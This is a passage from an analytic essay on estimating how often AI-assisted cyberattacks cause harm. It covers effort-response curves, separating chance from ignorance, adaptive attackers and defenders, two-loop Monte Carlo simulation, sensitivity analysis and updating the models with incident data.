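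It helps to ask whether a result at one target would change your forecast for another. If p differs between targets and you know how it varies, the forecast for a second target stays at 5% after either a success or sixty failures at the first. If all targets share one unknown p, a success at the first raises the forecast for the second to 24%, and sixty failures lower it to 0.3%.

An evaluator can find out which meaning applies by comparing success counts across several targets, as described earlier for tasks. Repeating the attack on a single target can't show this, however many times the evaluator runs it.

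Real data usually involve both. Kaplan and Garrick sketched a two-stage calculation for a similar problem, estimating the failure rate of a turbine at one power plant. The analyst first combines general knowledge with the records of similar plants to estimate a "population variability curve", which describes how the rate differs from plant to plant. The analyst then updates that curve with the record of the plant in question. The earlier estimate for a new task after 60 failures used the second stage, with Beta(0.2, 3.8) as the population curve.

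Whether the population curve represents chance or ignorance depends on the question. For a criminal group that picks companies at random, the differences between companies are chance, because the next company could be any of them. For an intelligence agency targeting one particular weapons manufacturer, the same curve describes ignorance about that manufacturer's defences, which a security test at the company would reduce. If three agencies target the same manufacturer, the same ignorance applies to all three attacks.

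The parameters of the population curve, α and β, are also uncertain, because the evaluator estimates them from a limited number of targets. This ignorance adds to the real differences within the population. In a model of many criminal groups, each campaign should draw its own p, but all campaigns in one run should use the same α and β.

### Separate spreads in earthquake engineering

Earthquake engineers already draw families of curves like this. A fragility curve gives the probability that a component of a nuclear plant fails at a given strength of shaking. The US National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviews guidance from an expert committee on earthquake hazards. The committee insisted on separating chance from ignorance and showing users the full extent of the ignorance. It expected analysts who followed the guidance to spend much, and perhaps most, of their effort on handling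 uncertainty.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes a component's capacity, the shaking at which it fails, as a product of three terms:

A = A_m × ε_R × ε_U

A_m is the best estimate of the median capacity. The factor ε_R stands for randomness around the median, and ε_U for ignorance of the true median. Both usually have lognormal distributions, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The standard deviations of those logarithms are β_R and β_U, which are unrelated to the β of the Beta distribution.

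Zentner, Nadjarian and colleagues (2008), in *Numerical Calculation of Fragility Curves for Probabilistic Seismic Risk Assessment*, give the resulting formula for the probability of failure at shaking a:

P(a, Q) = Φ{[ln(a/A_m) + β_U Φ⁻¹(Q)] / β_R}

Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. Q is the analyst's confidence that the true probability of failure is lower than P. Each Q gives one curve of the family. A small β_R makes every curve steep, while a large β_U spreads the curves far apart. The average of the whole family is a composite curve,

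P(a) = Φ[ln(a/A_m) / β_C], with β_C = √(β_R² + β_U²)

Zentner and colleagues estimated these numbers for a reactor's cooling system. They first simulated its response while varying only the earthquake and the soil, which gave β_R = 0.14. Varying the structures' properties too gave β_C = 0.42, so β_U is about 0.40. The median capacity was 2.40 times a reference level of shaking.

At 1.5 times the reference level, the median curve gives a 0.04% chance of failure, the composite curve about 13%, and the 95% curve 91%. Most of the 13% is the chance that the cooling system is weaker than the engineers think, in which case it would fail in nearly every earthquake of that strength. The figure therefore doesn't mean that identical systems would fail in about one such earthquake in eight.

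The soil is also an example of Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's point. Zentner and colleagues counted it as random, but the IAEA lists soil stiffness as uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. For one plant, the repetition test supports the IAEA's classification, because the ground under the plant is the same in every earthquake. Reclassifying the soil this way would lower β_R and raise β_U but leave β_C unchanged. The IAEA puts some inputs, such as structural damping, in both categories.

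### A fragility curve for effort

The formula works for attacks if effort replaces shaking:

s(e, Q) = Φ{[ln(e/e_m) + β_U Φ⁻¹(Q)] / β_R}

e_m is the best estimate of the median effort needed for success. β_R measures how much the effort needed varies from run to run and target to target, and β_U measures ignorance about the median. In a hypothetical example, e_m is $1,000, β_R is 1 and β_U is 1.5.

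| Effort | 5% curve | Median curve | 95% curve | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.002% | 5% | 80% | 19% |
| $1,000 | 0.7% | 50% | 99.3% | 50% |
| $5,000 | 20% | 95% | almost 100% | 81% |

Ignorance raises the average chance of success at low effort, from 5% to 19%, and lowers it at high effort, from 95% to 81%. A modeller who enters only the best-estimate curve will therefore underestimate the chance of success for attackers with small budgets, who are usually the most numerous. The 19% comes largely from scenarios in which the attack takes much less effort than expected, which makes it easier for all of these attackers at once.

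Two spread parameters can't represent every kind of ignorance. The formula assumes that enough effort will succeed against any target. If a share π of targets is impossible, the curve again needs the factor 1 − π, and the modeller has to treat doubt about π separately. The formula also shifts the whole curve along the effort axis without changing its slope, so it doesn't cover doubt about the slope.

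Nuclear engineers often summarise a component by the shaking at which they have 95% confidence that its chance of failure is below 5%. The 5% describes chance and the 95% describes ignorance. In the invented attack, the corresponding effort is

$1,000 × exp[−1.645 × (1 + 1.5)] ≈ $16

On the median curve, success reaches 5% only at about $193. The twelvefold difference comes from ignorance, and better tests could reduce it. A document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the common shortcut of using the level at which the chance of failure is 1%. The composite curve for the invented attack reaches 1% at about $15, so the shortcut works well here.

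According to the IAEA, engineers usually assume that a component that has passed a test meets the 95% and 5% standard at the level of the test. AI evaluators can't make that assumption. They need 59 runs without a success at a given effort before they can say with 95% confidence that the success rate there is below 5%, and that result applies only to the test conditions and elicitation methods they tried.

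### Attackers who choose

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods built for accidents and natural hazards, which don't react to information, go wrong when applied to people who seek it out before they act. They were answering a claim that probabilities for terrorism are fundamentally no different from probabilities for engineered systems.

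In one of their examples, a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who learns of the ranking always chooses the middle one, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen. If another attacker trusts the ranking and chooses whichever attack it lists as most likely to succeed, even a random ranking would come true.

The objection holds even if the analysis stays secret. In another example, attack A would succeed with probability 30% and attack B with probability 60%. A successful attack on an unprotected target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000. A standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends protecting B heavily.

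But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker then chooses B. Otherwise the attacker tries A. Protecting only B saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both saves 576,000. The recommendation changes although the defender's information hasn't. Depending on what the attacker can find out, the probability that the attacker chooses A is 0, 30% or 40%. (One sentence in the paper gives 1 in place of 0.)

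Brown and Cox also show what can happen when analysts combine different types of attacker. Their figures are invented.

| Attackers | Success with attack A | Success with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups. The combined row makes A look about four times as dangerous only because A's users have mostly been elite attackers. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and pushes attackers towards B, the success rate of each group roughly doubles. This is a good reason to use separate effort-response curves, and it shows that a curve fitted to past attacks also reflects the attackers' past choices.

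Probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense expresses what the analyst knows, so it can apply even to an attacker's deliberate choice. A modeller who can't predict which of a thousand companies a gang will choose can reasonably treat the choice as chance. An effort-response curve gives only the chance of success for a stated attacker type, target and effort. Attackers' choices mainly affect the number of campaigns and how much effort they are willing to spend.

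But an attacker's choices can also change the curve. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough, so patient attackers succeed more often. Scouting has the same effect. Suppose an attack on one of twenty companies would always succeed, and an attack on any of the other nineteen would always fail. An attacker who picks a company at random succeeds 5% of the time. One who can check five companies first succeeds 25% of the time, and one who can check all twenty always succeeds. So the differences between targets are a matter of chance only when the attacker can't see them.

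AI systems may make such checks cheap. In the tests described earlier, GPT-5 could exploit only two of the 2,849 recent smart contracts, but an attacker who can afford to scan them all doesn't have to guess which two. The modeller should therefore state whether the curve assumes that attackers choose targets at random, after limited scouting, or after a full search. If nobody knows which applies, that is ignorance, and each possibility needs its own curve.

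One reply to Brown and Cox was that intelligence analysts already account for what attackers know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answer that analysts can't account for what they don't know themselves. They recommend listing the probabilities that fit the available information (the "uncertainty set") and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set. They accept that the usefulness of probabilistic risk assessment depends on how analysts do it.

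Their objection matters most when someone uses a risk model to decide where to put defences, because attackers will respond to the decision. The modeller then has to recalculate the attackers' choices for each proposed defence. The objection matters less for an estimate of this year's damage from thousands of opportunistic attacks against current defences.

### Belief and plausibility

A distribution over curves requires the modeller to assign probabilities even where there is almost no evidence. Lohn (2026) proposes an alternative in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The title refers to the habit of asking experts how probable they think an AI catastrophe is.

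Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief measures the evidence for a star, which is one side in six, or 17%. Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides are known to be blank, so plausibility is four in six, or 67%. The gap between belief and plausibility is ignorance. If you had seen all six sides, both would equal the ordinary probability.

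Calculating a single probability requires an assumption about the unknown sides. Lohn assumes they are like the known ones, which gives one in three. Assuming instead that each unknown side has an even chance of having a star gives five in twelve, or about 42%. The evidence doesn't favor either assumption.

This approach suits the part of an effort-response curve that extends beyond the tests. Suppose there are 100 kinds of target, and evaluators test 80 of them with up to $1,000 of effort each. Assume for simplicity that one test settles whether a given effort is enough for that kind of target.

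| Effort | Shown to succeed | Shown to fail | Unknown | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | 70 | 20 | 10% | 30% |
| $1,000 | 24 | 56 | 20 | 24% | 44% |
| $10,000 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 24% | 100% |

At $10,000, belief stays at 24% because nobody has demonstrated any further successes. Plausibility jumps to 100% because no target is known to have withstood that much effort. A fitted curve would pass smoothly from $1,000 to $10,000 and hide where the evidence ends.

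Lohn's formula converts such evidence into a probability by dividing the evidence for success by the total evidence for and against it. At $10,000 this gives 24/(24 + 0), or 100%, which is absurd. The two numbers are more trustworthy as a range than when combined into a single probability.

The range can also help experts see where they disagree. Lohn cites a study in which one group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and another put it at 25%. Both could hold the same belief of 0.05% if the sceptics also had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the worried group had almost none. They would then disagree about the evidence against a catastrophe. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the groups about belief and plausibility.

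Combining experts' judgments is a weakness of the method. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and assign the rest of their certainty to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine them, gives a belief and plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule, another standard way, treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange and varied results. Experts also have less practice with belief and plausibility than with probabilities.

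Kaplan and Garrick argued that probability is the only tool left when data are insufficient. Lohn replies that a probability distribution imposes a structure that the evidence rarely justifies. The choice of method depends partly on the kind of harm. Lohn considers methods for chance often appropriate for cyber intrusions, which are common enough to yield useful statistics, but sees ignorance as dominant for existential risks.

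A range also has drawbacks for a risk model. Ten campaigns at $10,000 would have between 2.4 and 10 expected successes, and someone setting a budget may want one figure. The range doesn't show whether attackers would succeed together or separately, so the modeller still has to work out which attackers share the same unknowns. For efforts beyond the test budget, it makes sense to publish the range next to the extrapolated probability. If a fitted curve gives 45% at $10,000, a range of 24% to 100% shows how much of that figure depends on the form of the curve.

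## Calculating how often harm occurs

The last calculation turns effort-response curves into a harm frequency, the expected number of harmful events per year. For each attacker type, the modeller multiplies the number of campaigns per year by their average chance of success, then adds up the types:

H = Σₖ nₖ × ∫ sₖ(e) fₖ(e) de

nₖ is the number of campaigns per year by attackers of type k, sₖ(e) is their curve, and fₖ(e) is the distribution of the effort they spend before they stop. The model of Clymer and colleagues is this calculation for a single attacker type, with effort measured in days.

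Suppose well-resourced attackers run 20 campaigns a year. 60% of the campaigns stop after a month, when the chance of success is 2%. Another 30% stop after three months, at 6%, and the last 10% continue for a year and reach 20%. The average chance of success is 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 5%, so the 20 campaigns produce an average of one success a year. Multiplying that rate by the damage per success gives the expected annual damage, and multiplying it by the share of successes that are severe gives the frequency of severe events. To find the uplift, the modeller repeats the calculation for attackers without the AI system, using their own curves and campaign numbers, and subtracts the result from the figure with the system.

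### Attacks that need several steps

If an attack needs several steps, its chance of success is

P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

Each factor is the chance that an attacker who has completed all the earlier steps will complete the next one. Many modellers will have only an overall average for each step, and multiplying those averages gives the wrong answer when success at different steps shares a cause.

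Suppose half of all companies have weak defences, where every step succeeds 90% of the time, and half have strong defences, where every step succeeds 10% of the time. Each step succeeds 50% of the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance that two steps both succeed. The true figure is ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 41%. For four steps, multiplying the averages gives 6%, while the true figure is 33%.

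Multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer because nine out of ten attackers who complete the first step are inside weak companies, where the second step is easy too. Among all attackers who complete the first step, the second succeeds 82% of the time, so both steps succeed in 50% × 82% = 41% of attempts. An evaluator who tests the second step by placing the agent inside a randomly chosen network will measure 50% instead of 82%. The modeller can correct for this by multiplying the success rates separately for each kind of company and then averaging the results.

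A shared cause has the opposite effect on alternative methods. When an attacker can try two methods for the same step, Murray and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one works as

P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

If an attacker tries two independent methods, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 51%. If both methods exploit the same weakness and always succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30%. It is also 30% if the attacker has time for only one of them, a case that Murray and colleagues treat separately.

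The steps also share the attacker's limited effort. Suppose each of four steps takes 10 days on average and follows the exponential curve that Littlewood and colleagues considered. A single step has a 95% chance of finishing within 30 days. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 82%, but this allows 30 days for each step. The chance of finishing all four within 30 days in total is 35%. A modeller who has a separate curve for each step therefore has to add up the effort in each simulated campaign and compare the total with the attacker's limit.

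### Simulation with two loops

The formula for H gives an expected number. A planner may also need the chance of a year with ten successes, and may want to know how much of the answer depends on facts that nobody has established. Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, can provide both. Because attackers who use the same AI system share the same ignorance about it, the simulation needs two loops, one inside the other:

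1. **Outer loop.** Draw one value for each unknown that many campaigns share, such as the parameters of the curves, the average gap between tests and reality, and the average number of campaigns per year.
2. **Inner loop.** Keep those values fixed and simulate one year. Draw the number of campaigns, then draw a target, an amount of effort and an outcome for each, and the damage if it succeeds.
3. Repeat the inner loop for thousands of simulated years. The shares of years with at least one success, at least two, and so on form one frequency curve.
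4. Return to the outer loop, draw new values and produce another curve.

The result is a family of frequency curves of the kind that Kaplan and Garrick drew.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives guidance on this method in *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), which isn't legally binding. Superfund is EPA's programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. The document's appendices, which begin with *Sensitivity Analysis* (2001), call the method two-dimensional Monte Carlo analysis and use "variability" for chance and "uncertainty" for ignorance. In one example, 5,000 draws in the inner loop and 1,000 in the outer loop give five million draws of each input and 1,000 risk distributions.

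Another EPA example shows how to read the output. It uses the hazard quotient, which is a person's exposure to a chemical divided by a reference level. The analyst is 95% confident that the quotient is below 16 for someone at the 95th percentile of the population. The percentile reflects differences between people, and the confidence level reflects the analyst's uncertainty. EPA warns that if a single loop handles both, readers can't separate them in the result.

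PNNL researchers used the same two loops in their nuclear safety study, which modelled the pressure at which cracked welds between different metals fail. *The mc2d package*, by Pouillot, Delignette-Muller and colleagues, documents tools for two-dimensional simulation in the statistical language R, so a modeller doesn't have to write the loops from scratch.

If the outer loop has too few draws, two runs of the same model can give very different averages. A possibility with a 20% probability, for example, will typically turn up between 12 and 28 times in 100 draws. With 10,000 draws, its share will typically be between 19% and 21%. EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) advises assessors to run more simulations than they think necessary, repeat them with different random draws, and check that the extremes of the output are stable as well as the average.

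Unknowns that depend on each other must be drawn jointly. EPA illustrates this with a line fitted to measurements of soil and dust, where a higher intercept tends to go with a lower slope. Drawing the two independently produces lines that don't fit the data. The fitted α and β of a Beta distribution also depend on each other, so the outer loop should draw them as a pair.

Murray and colleagues in effect use only the outer loop, so their results don't show how much one year could differ from the next. They acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, and that rare catastrophes may account for much of the expected harm. Suppose 99% of successes cost $0.5 million and 1% cost $100 million. The average is about $1.5 million, and the costliest 1% account for two-thirds of it. With two successes a year, expected damage is about $3 million, but the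 inner loop would show that 98% of years have no catastrophe and cost about $1 million on average.

### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, unskilled attackers run 1,000 campaigns a year and well-resourced attackers run 20. None of them could succeed without the AI system. The modeller assigns an 80% probability to a low set of success rates and 20% to a high set, in which the AI system is much more useful against real targets than the tests suggest. For simplicity, these are the only two possibilities, and 1% of successes are severe.

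| | Low rates (80% belief) | High rates (20% belief) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per unskilled campaign | 0.1% | 2% | 0.48% |
| Success per well-resourced campaign | 5% | 40% | 12% |
| Successes a year, unskilled | 1 | 20 | 4.8 |
| Successes a year, well-resourced | 1 | 8 | 2.4 |
| **All successes a year** | **2** | **28** | **7.2** |
| Severe events a year | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.072 |

A simulation would produce two frequency curves for this case. The next table gives the chance of at least a given number of successes in one year. The "combined" column weights the two curves by belief, and the last column shows the error from treating the mean success rates as known.

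| Successes in a year | Low rates | High rates | Combined | Mean treated as known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 87% | almost 100% | 89% | 99.9% |
| At least 5 | 5% | almost 100% | 24% | 85% |
| At least 10 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 20% | 19% |
| At least 20 | almost 0 | 96% | 19% | almost 0 |
| At least 30 | almost 0 | 37% | 7% | almost 0 |

A planner who prepares for the mean of 7.2 successes will probably prepare for the wrong number, because a total close to seven is unlikely on either curve. There is about a one in five chance of twenty or more successes, but treating the mean as known makes twenty look impossible and five look likely.

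The error also affects longer periods. If severe events arrive independently at a known rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − exp(−10 × rate). For the low rate it is 18% and for the high rate 94%, so the combined chance is

0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 94% ≈ 33%

Putting the mean of 0.072 into the formula gives a 51% chance of at least one severe event in ten years. Both calculations give the same expected number of severe events, 0.72, but in the correct one most of them fall in the high case, where the expected number is nearly three. Treating the mean as known therefore overstates the chance of any severe event and understates the chance of several. It gives a 4% chance of three or more, while the correct figure is about 11%.

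A modeller can make nearly the same mistake by starting from a correct yearly figure. The chance of a severe event in the first year is 6.5%. Compounding that over ten years as if the years were independent gives 49%, which would be right only if every year brought a new AI system with its own independent 20% chance of high rates. The 33% would be right if the same rates applied for all ten years. New AI systems will replace old ones during that time but will probably share some of their strengths, so the real figure should lie between 33% and 49%.

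A capability flag can't represent this case, because the AI system has the capability under both sets of rates, with some attacks succeeding even under the low one. A flag of one gives 1,020 successes a year, about ten of them severe, whichever set is true. A flag of zero gives none. Someone who enters 20% as the probability that the capability exists gets 204 successes a year, 28 times the correct mean. None of these entries distinguishes the low rates, which give 2 successes a year, from the high rates, which give 28. They also don't show that unskilled attackers cause half of the successes under the low rates and 71% under the high rates. That share affects which safeguards are worth paying for, because some delay a novice by weeks and an expert by hours.

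### Attackers who react to success

The worked case keeps the number of campaigns fixed. Suppose a new AI system doubles the success rate of well-resourced attackers from 5% to 10%. If they still run 20 campaigns a year, their successes rise from one to two. But the better odds may attract more attackers or lead existing ones to attack more often. If the number of campaigns also doubles, to 40, there are four successes a year, four times the original number.

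If the number of campaigns grows in proportion to s^η, where s is the success rate, the frequency of harm grows in proportion to s^(1+η). The exponent η measures how strongly attackers react to a change in the success rate. Doubling the success rate doubles the frequency if η is zero, quadruples it if η is one, and multiplies it by eight if η is two.

The reaction may also be sudden. In SaferAI's ransomware model, a success brings in $165,000 in ransom on average, so a campaign that costs $12,000 breaks even at a success rate of about 7.3%. At 5% it brings in $8,250 on average and loses money, while at 10% it brings in $16,500 and makes a profit. A small improvement that takes the success rate past the break-even point could attract many more campaigns than a larger one that leaves it below.

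Attackers may also persist longer. In the earlier example, 60% of well-resourced campaigns stopped after one month, 30% after three and 10% after a year. If better prospects change these shares to 40%, 40% and 20%, the average success rate rises from 5% to 7.2% even if the curve stays the same. If the new AI system also doubles the chance of success at every campaign length, the average becomes 14.4%, and 40 campaigns produce almost six successes a year.

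Practical limits can weaken these reactions. The simulated experts that Murray and colleagues used predicted only modest growth in campaigns per group, citing a higher risk of police detection and a shortage of infrastructure. A modeller who assumes that campaigns grow in proportion to profit therefore needs to cap them at the number the available people can run.

### Defenders who adapt and targets that run out

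Defenders react too, but usually with a delay, and their speed matters as much as the strength of their eventual response. Suppose there are 20 well-resourced campaigns a year with a 5% success rate, and both numbers double on 1 January. Defenders need six months to bring the success rate back to 5%, and attackers take another three months to notice and return to 20 campaigns a year. The year then contains 2 successes in the first half, 0.5 in the third quarter and 0.25 in the fourth. The total of 2.75 is less than the 4 expected without any defensive reaction, but well above the original 1.

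Easy targets can also run out. In the high case, unskilled attackers succeed in 2% of campaigns. Suppose this is because 50 of 2,500 companies have a flaw that anyone with the AI system can exploit, while the rest are safe from unskilled attackers. If each campaign picks a company at random and every victim repairs the flaw afterwards, 1,000 campaigns a year produce about 16 successes in the first year, 11 in the second and 7 in the third. A model with a fixed success rate would give 20 every year.

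If the attackers can scan all 2,500 companies with little effort, they may breach all 50 in the first year and find nothing in the second. The fixed rate then underestimates breaches in the first year and overestimates them in the second. Because new flaws also appear, the number of successes per year eventually settles at the number of companies that become vulnerable each year, provided attackers find the flaws before anyone repairs them. For harms of this kind, knowing how many new weaknesses appear each year matters more than knowing the precise success rate.

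A simulation can include all these reactions by dividing the year into months and updating the number of campaigns, the defences and the remaining targets at the end of each month. The strength and speed of each reaction are unknown and affect many campaigns at once, so they belong in the outer loop.

### The dispute over static models

Most published AI risk models leave out these reactions by criminals and defenders. Critics of SaferAI's approach consider this a more serious fault than errors in individual inputs. They add that companies or governments might intervene drastically if damage were visibly heading towards very high levels. The same AI systems might also help defenders find flaws in their own software before attackers do, although publicising many flaws at once could hurt organisations that are slow to install fixes. Any of these effects could change the total by more than a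 better estimate of one attack step would.

SaferAI's researchers largely accept this. They think the biggest drawback of their models is probably that they are static, and they aren't sure how the situation would change after the first attack of a given kind. Murray and colleagues left out improvements in defence because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, but they say the models can be extended to include these improvements. They also expect to revise and replace models regularly because cybercrime changes quickly. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to encrypt and steal its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it.

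SaferAI's researchers could link inputs such as the number of attacks and the damage with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions with a chosen strength of dependence. They haven't done so because experts would have to estimate more parameters, and bad estimates might be worse than leaving the link out. They also doubt that asking experts directly for total damage would capture these reactions any better.

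The objection about extra parameters is weaker than it seems, because modellers can test a range of values without estimates from experts. When assessors suspect that inputs are linked but lack the data to measure the link, EPA tells them to try a range of assumed dependencies and report how the findings change. A modeller could run the case above with η at 0, 1 and 2 and publish all three results. An explicit monthly rule would be a better tool for this than a copula in any case, because it can represent what attackers and defenders do after the first successful attack, and reviewers can challenge it. A copula only links inputs within a single draw.

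The critics are right that a static estimate becomes less reliable the further the AI system moves conditions away from those in the data. Forecasters can reasonably ignore most reactions when they predict a small increase next year. But if they predict a tenfold increase in damage and assume defences stay the same, the forecast is hard to believe, because losses on that scale would give nearly everyone involved a reason to change what they do.

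### Finding the inputs that matter

A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs most influence the result. The simplest measure in EPA's appendices is the sensitivity ratio, the percentage change in the output divided by the percentage change in an input. The ratio is of little use for a model that multiplies its factors, because it equals one for every factor. For example, a 10% increase in the number of campaigns, success probability or damage per success raises the expected damage from one attacker type by 10%. EPA therefore suggests weighting the ratio by how much each input could plausibly vary.

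The next table does this for the worked case. One input changes at a time, across an invented range, while the others stay at their means.

| Input | Range | Severe events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | Low set to high set | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Share of successes that are severe | 0.3% to 3% | 0.022 to 0.216 |
| Unskilled campaigns a year | 500 to 2,000 | 0.048 to 0.12 |
| Well-resourced campaigns a year | 10 to 40 | 0.060 to 0.096 |

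The share of successful attempts that cause severe harm matters almost as much as the success rates, but testing the AI system's capability would not reduce the uncertainty about that share. A study of past incidents could show how often a breach becomes a disaster, so someone with money for only one more study should compare that option with a better capability test.

Changing one input at a time misses the effect of inputs changing together. With high success rates and a 3% severe share, the model gives 0.84 severe events a year, almost twelve times the mean. The figure would be higher still if the number of campaigns rose with the success rate. Modellers should therefore also report the combinations of inputs that produce the worst results in the simulation.

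The most important inputs can also differ between the two loops. In EPA's example, the amount of tap water adults drink varies greatly from person to person, but researchers know the distribution well, so it adds a lot to the variation from chance and little to the uncertainty from ignorance. The average concentration of a chemical at a site may do the opposite. In the worked case, the random outcomes of campaigns explain nearly all the differences between years on one curve, while the success rates explain the gap between the curves.

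Murray and colleagues calculate how much each factor contributes to the increase in risk from AI using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In a model that multiplies its factors, each factor's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase, provided that every factor rises. For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' most likely values gave a 2.4-fold increase in damage with late-2025 AI. By this method, the higher chance of success accounts for about 57% of the increase, additional groups for 21%, greater damage for 14% and additional campaigns per group for 8%.

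These shares don't show which inputs are most uncertain, so Murray and colleagues measured how much the distribution of total damage changes when a factor's value becomes known. They found that the number of groups, the number of campaigns, the chance of success and the damage contributed about equally, and that knowing any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty. Better capability tests alone are therefore unlikely to make these estimates precise.

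### Checking the result against incidents

A harm frequency is a prediction, so modellers can compare it with what happens. Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models repeatedly with evaluations, incidents and red-team results. For the worked case, the new belief in the high rates follows from Bayes' rule:

0.2 × P(evidence | high) / [0.2 × P(evidence | high) + 0.8 × P(evidence | low)]

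A year without a severe event has a probability of 98% under the low rates and 76% under the high ones, so observing one lowers the belief in the high rates only from 20% to 16%. Lesser successes are much more common and provide much stronger evidence, as the table shows. Each row starts from a 20% belief in the high rates.

| Evidence | New belief in the high rates |
|---|---|
| One year without a severe event | 16% |
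| Six years without a severe event | 5% |
| One severe event in the first year | 73% |
| One month without any success | 3% |
| Three successes in one month | 99% |

A first year without a disaster is therefore very weak evidence of safety. If a company can count ordinary breaches, a month or two of data may be enough to distinguish the two cases.

This speed depends on complete records. Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish little about their failures, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation, and undetected breaches go unreported. Two known successes in a year would fit the low rates if every success became public, or the high rates if only 7% did. If the share of successes that becomes public is entirely unknown, the count alone can't separate the two cases.

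Two independent lists of breaches can help to estimate what share of all breaches each list captures. Suppose insurers know of ten breaches, the police know of eight, and four appear on both lists. The police list contains four of the insurers' ten, which suggests that the police know of about 40% of all breaches. The total would then be about 8 / 0.4 = 20. This total is too low if the same victims tend to contact both insurers and the police, which seems likely.

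The number of campaigns needs checking too. The high rates produce 28 successes from 1,020 campaigns, or about one in 36, so two successes could come from about 73 campaigns at the high rates instead of 1,020 at the low ones. Defenders who record failed attacks as well as successful ones can tell whether the AI system is weak or there were just few campaigns that year. The difference matters for later years because the number of campaigns can rise as soon as more attackers start using the AI system.

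Bayes' rule compares only the possibilities that the modeller has listed. If ten successes occur in a year, the rule raises the probability of the high rates to roughly 27%. But ten successes have a probability of less than one in 10,000 under either set of rates, so the modeller should conclude that the model is wrong. Before updating, the modeller should calculate how surprising the evidence is under every listed possibility. A real model should also use a continuous range of success rates instead of two sets.

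Incident counts also go out of date. A year with few incidents involving one AI system is weak evidence about its successor, which may have a much higher curve. The modeller can carry over what they learned from the incidents about reporting, attackers' budgets and the share of severe events, but needs to test the new system's success rates. Until the results arrive, they should move the probability they give to high rates back towards its starting value.
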